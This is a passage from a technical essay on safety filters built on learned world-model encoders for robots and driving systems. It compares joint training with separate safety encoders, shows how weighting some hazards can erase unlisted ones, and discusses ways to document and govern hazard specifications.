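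*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes this problem in medicine, where a guarantee that holds on average across all patients can hide failures in some groups because better results in others offset them. Calibrating each group separately often makes the predictions more cautious and less informative.

A designer could likewise set a separate 2% limit for block hazards. The separate encoder's filter would need only a small adjustment to meet it. But the add-on classifier gives the two scenes in each pair almost exactly the same score, so for each additional hazard it refused in the pairs, it would also have to refuse the safe counterpart.

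### Running the planner

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in the same 150 episodes. The shares of goals reached and planners stopped are based on the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, and the contact rates are based on all 150.

| Filter | Goals reached | Planner stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
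| Full state, from the simulator | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Add-on classifier | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Joint training | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter and had far fewer contacts. The other two filters braked so often that most episodes ran out of time.

But the separate encoder also had the most contacts of the three learned filters, in about 7% of episodes against 4% and 1%. Nine of its episodes ended at a wall. The calibration may explain part of this, since a filter that catches more block hazards at the same overall miss rate must miss more wall hazards. A ball that keeps moving also has more chances to hit something. The threshold also came from random actions, so the 2% bound does not strictly cover the actions a planner proposes. Mootz and colleagues did not test these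 explanations. A designer who counted only collisions would choose the jointly trained filter, although it kept the planner from reaching two-thirds of the goals.

The results come from one maze and one world model. The original and joint models were each trained once, while the separate encoder was trained three times, once for each set of 50 episodes.

### Why joint training changed so little

If the joint model had learned the labels perfectly, it would have kept the block, because a predictor cannot get every label right from the latent and the action if both scenes of a pair have the same latent. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result for deterministic environments. If the prediction loss and the loss on an added target both reach zero, the encoder must also separate situations whose target values differ only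 later, after the same sequence of actions. The theorem does not establish how close ordinary training comes to zero loss, and in the maze, training evidently did not come close enough to keep the block.

In their own experiment, joint training worked better than training on labels alone. Each image contained between zero and eight objects, each action added or removed one, and the label marked one particular count. Training on the label alone sorted the images roughly into three groups, and training on latent prediction alone collapsed them into one. Training on both produced nine clusters, one for each count. This may be because every action changed the count, so predicting the next latent linked all the counts to the labelled one. That explanation wouldn't apply to the maze, where no action moves the block.

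#### The weight on the labels

Mootz and colleagues gave the label loss in the maze a weight of one and report no other value. A loss with that weight can have very little effect. In *HarmonyDream*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that the reward loss in a Dreamer model was about a hundredth of the image loss, which sums errors over every pixel. They tried reward weights of 1, 10 and 100 on three simulated robot-arm tasks, and the higher weights let the robot learn from much less experience. In one task, the model with a weight of one predicted that a lever was moving with the arm when the arm had not lifted it. A weight of 100 corrected this. Removing the image loss gave poor and erratic results.

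This makes the low weight a plausible explanation, but the maze model has no pixel loss, so the imbalance may be smaller there. Reweighting does not always help. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) tested automatic reweighting on four Atari games, where it matched fixed weights in one and did worse in the other three.

Two losses can also interact in ways that testing each alone would not predict. *MA-JEPA* (2026) trains teams of agents and uses two kinds of loss to shape each agent's representation, one for outcomes such as reward and the other, at a tenth of the strength, for predicting latents. Teams won 77.0% of games on average with both losses, compared with 71.1% with the outcome loss alone, 69.8% with the prediction loss alone and 73.9% with neither. Each version had only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

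A higher label weight could also weaken features in the shared latent that the planner needs. Levy found that an added loss on one feature can strengthen other features that help to predict it and weaken those that compete with them. The maze results cannot show whether features the planner needs are weakened, because the planner never used the jointly trained latent.

#### Differences between the encoders

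Besides having a different loss from the joint encoder, the separate encoder is a convolutional network instead of a transformer, its latent is about a tenth of the size, and it has the brake time as an extra target. Any of these differences could have made the block easier to learn. Mootz and colleagues did not train the transformer on labels alone or use the convolutional network in the joint design, so their results don't isolate the effect of separation from the effects of architecture and target.

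Another possible explanation is that the ball's position and velocity already predict most wall hazards, so information from the image would do little to reduce the label loss. This cannot be the whole reason, because the separate encoder also received the position and velocity and still learned the block.

Adding a safety target to a shared latent can work well, as it did with the cart's position in the cart-and-pole experiment. That target was an exact position rather than a yes-or-no label, and the small encoders received the physical state directly. Kim and colleagues also improved their wax filter by adding a full infrared image as a target. A more detailed target might have helped in the maze too, but nobody has tested this.

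### Retraining an existing encoder

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) built safety filters on six encoders. They compared freezing each encoder with letting the filter's loss retrain it, keeping the architecture fixed. Across three simulated tasks, retraining reduced the number of safety violations in 16 of 18 cases. Safety training can therefore improve an encoder without a change in architecture.

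The table shows the results for DINO-CLS, a version of DINOv2 that summarizes the image in a single vector. Each entry gives the average number of unsafe states per episode, followed by the share of successful episodes.

| Task | No filter | Frozen encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid puts an apple in a bowl | 4.98; 36% | 1.28; 34% | 0.42; 44% |
| Car passes two obstacles, seen from above | 8.18; 98% | 4.96; 98% | 0.60; 98% |
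| Car drives to a goal among hazards | 61.06; 100% | 48.62; 44% | 30.68; 26% |

In the last task, retraining made the filter more cautious, and success fell with five of the six encoders. But in the maze, the separate encoder let the planner reach more goals. The two studies are hard to compare on this point because Tabbara and colleagues did not set their filters to the same miss rate, so a filter with fewer violations may just have intervened more often.

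Safety labels alone were not always enough to train a good encoder. When Tabbara and colleagues trained one from scratch for the filter, it reduced violations in all three tasks, but the humanoid succeeded in only 2% of episodes. Retraining an encoder that already recognized many visual features generally worked better.

Retraining the encoder also broke the world model's predictor, which had learned to work with the old latents. An engineer then has to either retrain the predictor as well or keep the old encoder for planning and use the new one only for the filter. The second option is the separate design, which requires running two encoders but lets the engineer change the safety labels without affecting the planner.

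### Risk labels in driving models

*RiskWorld* learns to identify which object endangers a car, using a frozen V-JEPA 2 video encoder and 6,916 simulated driving scenarios. It trains on a label for the risky object and on recorded future positions, distances and the time at which the danger arises. The table shows the results of removing these future targets or the video features. F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of risky objects found.

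| Version | Overall F1 | Collision F1 | Static-obstacle F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 63.0% | 56.0% | 69.5% | 2.1% |
| No future targets | 61.6% | 57.5% | 65.4% | 4.4% |
| No video features | 50.6% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 21.3% |

The future targets halved the false alarm rate and helped with static obstacles, but they slightly lowered the collision score. The gain came without any change to the encoder. This need not contradict the maze result, because *RiskWorld* also receives the position and track of every object as separate inputs, so a static obstacle can reach the model even if the video encoder drops it. Every version kept the basic risk label and none trained the video encoder, so these tests do not compare joint training with a separate encoder.

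In another test, a planner saw only the objects that a method had selected as risky, with everything else masked. In scenes with static obstacles, the planner never collided when it saw everything, but it collided in 5.3% of scenes when it saw only the object that the labels marked as risky. With *RiskWorld*'s selections, it collided in 24.2%. So even an encoder that learned the labels perfectly would have removed information this planner needed if it kept only what they marked.

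*WTR-Drive* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the joint design. The system generates 32 possible paths and learns to predict whether each one leads to a collision or near-collision, which object is involved and when. The labels come from simulations that training already runs to score the paths. The losses for these predictions have weights of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, compared with 1 for the path's overall score, and their gradients can reach the image encoder because the whole system is trained together.

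WTR-Drive scored 94.66 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, compared with a published 93.70 for Drive-JEPA, the system it extends. On a newer version of the benchmark, it scored higher overall (88.24 vs. 87.80) but slightly lower on avoiding at-fault collisions (98.25 vs. 98.40). Xing and colleagues changed several parts of the system at once, ran each version only once and kept the risk labels in every version, so their results don't show how much the labels contributed.

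The two driving studies agree only that their systems performed well overall with detailed risk labels. *RiskWorld* gives evidence that some of these labels helped modestly, while the WTR-Drive results do not isolate a benefit from them. Neither study confirms or contradicts the finding that joint training did little for the block. Xing and colleagues propose a suitable control for their own system, which is to set the three risk weights to zero and keep training on the paths' component scores.

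## Hazards that nobody listed

Hazard weights and safety labels protect only against hazards that someone has thought of. Any other hazard has only the weight that the rest of the loss gives it, and increasing the weight on named hazards can reduce the number of bits it gets.

### How one weight takes bits from another hazard

Suppose the warehouse encoder has four bits per frame for three independent Gaussian features. Overall brightness has a variance of 8, while the position of a person in the aisle and the size of a wet patch on the floor each have a variance of 2. With equal weights, reverse water-filling gives brightness two bits and the other features one bit each, so all three errors are 0.5. The engineer then thinks of collisions with people, but not of skidding, and raises the weight on the person's position.

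| Weight on the person | Bits for brightness | Bits for the person | Bits for the wet patch | Error, person | Error, wet patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 2 |

At a weight of 64, the latent contains no information about the wet patch. The engineer's new loss doesn't reveal this omission, because the change in allocation lowers it from 33 to 6. If a skidding accident later leads the engineer to give the wet patch a weight of 64 too, the two hazards get two bits each and brightness gets none. The planner then can't detect a hazard that shows only in the lighting, such as a failed lamp above a stairway.

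The example exaggerates the effect because it has only three features. If a thousand similar features share the budget and all of them keep some bits, a weight of 64 on one feature raises the error on the others by only 0.4%. But a longer list that gave about 36 of the thousand features a weight of 64 would raise the water level by 16%. In the earlier example of the rare block, that rise would be enough to stop the encoder from ever recording a block with a weight of 2, which it had recorded two times in three.

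### Whether harm can be fully specified

A longer list would help, but Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no list can be complete. Let $O$ be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and $I$ the information in a system's specification. Young's central theorem states that

$$I(O;I)<H(O),$$

so the specification always tells us less about harm than there is to know. The proof has two premises. The first is that $O$ is external to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks. The second is that a perfect specification would need $I(O;I)=H(O)$, which would mean that the specification fully determines $O$. Since the premises contradict each other if the specification is perfect, Young concludes that it cannot be.

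The first premise already contains most of what the theorem is meant to prove. Information theory implies only that $I(O;I)$ cannot exceed $H(O)$, and the two can be equal even if $O$ is external. For example, a list of which warehouse doors are locked is external to the doors but can still be right about every one. Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions about formal systems and external reference that others could challenge.

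Young's argument from ambiguity is more persuasive. People use "harm" for physical injury, emotional distress and financial loss, and they weigh these differently. Young measures this ambiguity by the entropy of the distribution of meanings. A medical system told to minimize harm, for example, may have to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. Even perfect predictions would not settle which choice does less harm. The ambiguity is less of a problem for the warehouse robot, because people largely agree that running someone over is harmful. Young also suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones.

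Young proposes measuring the quality of a specification by the ratio $I(O;I)/H(O)$, which has the same form as the score Kim and colleagues used to measure how much a camera reveals about overheating. But the ratio doesn't account for severity. If a robot scuffs a shelf in one run out of 100 and injures someone in one run out of a million, a specification that identifies every scuff and misses every injury scores above 0.999.

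### Partial lists and unexamined defaults

The best reply is that an incomplete list of hazards can still be useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) agrees that a foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, and concludes that people must accept less than a full guarantee. Aviation already does this by limiting catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours, although nobody can yet quantify AI risks so precisely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe. Whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. For example, an encoder that drops wet patches on the floor does no harm in a warehouse where the floor is always dry.

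Young considers a similar reply, that doctors make life-and-death decisions without a complete definition of harm, and answers that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and across more domains, and are not inherently grounded in human values. Those differences matter less for a single robot with one job.

Without a list of hazards, plain squared error still sets a weight for each one, and nobody has reviewed those weights. But a partial list can do worse than this default. In the three-feature example, a weight of 8 on the person causes less total harm than equal weights as long as an error about the wet patch is less than 75% as harmful as an equal error about the person, ignoring any harm from errors in brightness. With a weight of 64, the limit drops to 31%. An engineer who suspects that the list is incomplete therefore has a reason to choose moderate weights.

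### Criteria that need no hazard list

A designer can also train on a broad criterion, such as pixel reconstruction or action reconstruction, and hope that it covers hazards nobody thought of. But pixel reconstruction gives small objects little weight, and action reconstruction can leave out stationary obstacles.

Cao and Bansal's filter, which reacts to prediction errors, can respond to causes of failure that nobody listed, such as a slippery floor. But it still evaluates safety with a value function trained on a specified set of failures, so it does not cover new kinds of harm.

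Experience can also add hazards to the list. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a method that turns yes-or-no danger warnings into rules that people can read. After one round in a test environment, it produced the rule that certain squares are dangerous to enter from the north but safe from the west. An engineer could check such a rule and then collect training scenes for it. However, the method still needs something that can recognize the danger and send the warning.

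### Several encoders

Two encoders with different distortion measures can each keep information that the other loses, as the separate safety encoder did for the world model in Mootz and colleagues' maze. Using two encoders takes extra computation and duplicates some information. Suppose the warehouse robot has one four-bit encoder with equal weights and another with a weight of 64 on the person. Together they use eight bits, but only one of those bits describes the wet patch, whose error stays at 0.5. A single ideal encoder with eight bits and equal weights would reduce each of the three errors to about 0.08.

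The case for separate encoders is therefore mainly practical. A team can retrain one for a new hazard without affecting the planner, and a mistake in one loss won't necessarily affect the other. The second encoder helps with an unlisted hazard only if its loss happens to give that hazard enough weight. Two losses with similar structures may share a weakness, as LPIPS and DISTS seemed to do in the image-quality tests.

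### Keeping the camera images

If the robot stores its camera images, engineers who later learn of a hazard can check the images for it and use them to retrain the encoder. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, calls for a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. With that record, an investigator could see that a block was in the image but missing from the inferred state.

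The archived images cannot prevent the first accident unless another component reads them while the robot is running. Compressing them to save space also applies another distortion measure. If the archive's codec blurs small objects, the block may be missing from the archived images too.

Keeping the images also puts privacy at risk, since they show where people go and what they do. Zhang and colleagues recommend that once developers have validated a simulator, they keep raw sensor data only for validation and delete what they don't need. They acknowledge that developers may not know which data are relevant until they have developed the model further. Unlisted hazards make relevance even harder to judge, because footage that looks unnecessary today may be the only record of such a hazard.

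### Constraints chosen at run time

A user may know about a hazard that the designer did not. In theory, an encoder can use this late information with little increase in rate. Mahmood and Wagner studied an encoder that receives the distortion measure only when the data arrive, with a decoder that never receives it. For simple sources and bounded distortion measures, they prove that the extra rate per symbol shrinks in proportion to $\ln n/n$ for a sequence of $n$ symbols. But the encoder must receive the measure before it compresses the data.

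#### AnySafe

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, built a safety filter that takes its constraint from the user but applies it after encoding. The user provides a picture of a situation to avoid, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of a table. The world model's encoder turns this picture into a latent $z_c$ and the current camera image into a latent $z$. A small network $P$, the failure projector, then maps both to a shorter list of numbers, and the filter calculates the margin

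$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\cos\big(P(z),P(z_c)\big).$$

The margin is low when the projector gives the two situations similar outputs, and a latent counts as a failure when the margin is at or below a threshold $\delta$. Agrawal and colleagues set $\delta$ by applying conformal prediction to pairs of images that a user would regard as the same failure, so that at least a chosen share of new pairs of this kind have margins at or below $\delta$.

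A robot also has to react before it reaches the failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a value function $V(z;z_c)$, which estimates the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does its best to stay away from the failure. They train it on rollouts from the world model, with randomly chosen images from the training data as constraints. At run time, the filter predicts the latent that a proposed action would lead to. If the value of that latent is above $\delta$, the action goes ahead, and otherwise an evasive policy takes over. The conformal guarantee covers the comparison of images but not errors in the learned value function.

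They first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and can only steer. Each constraint was an image of the car at a position it had to avoid by half a metre. Across 50 constraint images, the filter classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 94.2%. Its evasive policy kept the car safe in 92.4% of runs that started from states where this was possible. A filter trained for a single fixed constraint scored 96.5% and 90.8%, so the adjustable filter performed about as well. Balanced accuracy fell to 75.5% when the raw latents replaced the projector's output.

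A user can also change the size of the forbidden area without retraining the filter. When Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the filter for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres.

AnySafe was tested on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table. In replays of 30 recorded sweeps towards forbidden regions, fewer than 2% of the recorded states broke the distance limit with AnySafe. It was also compared with three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When the user's picture showed a place between two of those regions, only AnySafe identified the danger.

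#### What the projector discarded

A representation built for a named hazard can lose something nobody thought to include, as one experiment by Agrawal and colleagues shows. The projector for their simulated car learned only to compare positions, and they tried giving the filter the projected latents instead of the full ones.

| What the filter received | Balanced accuracy | Runs kept safe |
|---|---|---|
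| Full latents for the current state and the constraint | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Full latent for the state, projected latent for the constraint | 93.5% | 82.8% |
| Projected latents for both | 89.9% | 50.4% |

The projection had dropped the car's heading. A car driving towards the forbidden area can be in much more danger than one at the same position driving away from it. The list included the right hazard, but the latent no longer contained the information the car needed to avoid it.

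#### Why the encoder still sets the limit

The user's picture and the camera image go through the same encoder. Suppose the encoder ignores the warehouse block, and a user shows the filter a picture of a block in the aisle. The encoder produces the same latent as it would for a clear aisle, so the filter learns to avoid the robot's location in the picture, whether or not a block is there. If someone moves the block to another aisle, the filter still avoids the first location and lets the robot drive into the block. This may be worse than having no filter, because the user believes the hazard is now on the list.

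In the sweeping experiment, the encoder was a frozen DINOv2 network, so training the filter could not add detail to the latents. The projector may narrow the choice further. It was trained on object positions, so its training did not reward distinguishing a picture of a glass in the forbidden region from one of a sweet in the same place. Agrawal and colleagues list two other limits: AnySafe adapts only to images seen during the world model's training, and it needs many similarity labels.

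#### Constraints in words

An encoder can take a sentence naming a hazard as input before it compresses the image. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) feed an instruction such as "avoid the milk box" into a pretrained vision-language network together with the camera images. Their method is closer to Mahmood and Wagner's setup because the instruction can affect what the features contain.

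So far the benefit is limited. In a task where a simulated arm had to move a block past obstacles, a filter of this kind reduced collisions from 76% of episodes to 46%, but it also reduced task success from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that one cause may be averaging the network's features into a single vector, which may discard spatial detail. With objects the filter had not seen in training, its collision rate in two-object scenes rose from 26% to 52% in the first task and from 38% to 56% in the second.

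They also tested whether vision-language models could judge failures from a written constraint, which would remove the need for hand-written failure functions. The best of the eleven models recognized 95% of safe scenes but only 56% of failures, and several recognized almost no failures.

### Who should set the weights

Safety engineers list hazards first, and the rest of the safety argument depends on that list. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes this process for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It raises the question of who decides which hazards to include if a regulator is to evaluate the case, and notes that some definitions leave out harms to focus on particular hazards.

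The engineer who designs an encoder knows the bit budget and the units of the loss, but has no special authority to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. The people who work beside the robot bear the risk and may know about hazards the engineer has never seen, though few of them could say whether a weight in the loss should be 8 or 64. One solution is for the operator, the workers and any regulator to agree on the largest acceptable miss rate for each hazard. The engineer can then find weights that meet those limits and report what became less accurate as a result.

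A reviewer who only repeats the developer's tests will miss the same hazards. Zhang and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators also define the test conditions. They warn that developers may use the same learned model to train a system and to judge it. If the model understates the risk of skidding in the rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still pass the test. Similarly, a robot that cannot detect small blocks would pass a test in a warehouse simulator that leaves them out.

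### Proposals for validating learned environments

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes prediction from assurance, the justified confidence that a system will operate acceptably safely. A world model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but assurance also requires knowing how safety would change if visibility got worse or a sensor degraded. Zou observes that safety constraints, operating assumptions and limits on uncertainty often remain outside the world model.

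Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose a separate causal model that describes the conditions under which a system can operate safely, in a form that people can read and machines can check. Engineers can use it to trace hazards to safety requirements and to monitor the system at run time. The paper illustrates the method with examples from autonomous driving.

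Such a model would make it easier to see which hazards someone has considered. It is still a list, though, and a monitor has to measure the conditions on it. If the model includes wet floors but the monitor reads a latent that doesn't encode whether the floor is wet, the monitor cannot detect that condition.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* draws on Zhang and colleagues' brief to update a framework for overseeing AI systems. The framework requires whoever deploys a system to show that its learned environment is valid for the intended use before anyone relies on it. This requirement applies whenever the model's inferences move physical equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certification, whatever the type of model. A reviewer would ask what the environment must represent for this use, what real-world evidence shows that it does, where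 it stops being reliable, who approved the evidence and who can stop the deployment.

These questions suit an encoder well, because asking "what must it represent?" is close to asking what the distortion measure should preserve. But Zhang and colleagues find that no existing benchmark is adequate for assessing a world model for safety-critical use. They want current safety rules to keep requiring rigorous field trials until better tests exist.

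### A documented distortion measure

None of the York or Stanford proposals includes a record of the distortion measure itself, so the one proposed here is new, though an engineer can already measure most of what it would contain. The table gives an example of such a record for the three-feature encoder with a weight of 64 on the person.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss and budget | Weighted squared error, four bits per frame |
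| Features priced | Person's position 64, brightness 1, wet patch 1 (the default) |
| Approval | Who chose the weight of 64, and on what evidence |
| Hazards tested | Paired scenes with and without a person, a block and a wet patch, with the share that a filter separates |
| Known blind spots | Wet patches get no bits, and the camera does not show temperature |
| When to retest | After a change of encoder, camera, planner or site |

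An engineer can measure an implied weight in real camera images by removing an object from a set of images and calculating how much the loss rises when the decoder leaves that object out. If the loss doesn't use a decoder, the engineer can compare the latents of the images with and without the object.

If a filter separates all of 300 randomly chosen pairs of scenes, the engineer can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of such pairs. With 30 pairs, the limit is about 10%. Neither result applies to other hazards, or to the same hazard in different lighting.

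A program could find some blind spots without a list of hazards by removing objects at random from thousands of recorded images and reporting those whose removal barely changes the latent. Most would be harmless, such as a poster on a wall, but people who know the warehouse could look through them for anything dangerous. The search would miss hazards that never appeared in front of the camera, so the engineer would also need to add objects from accident reports and other sites.
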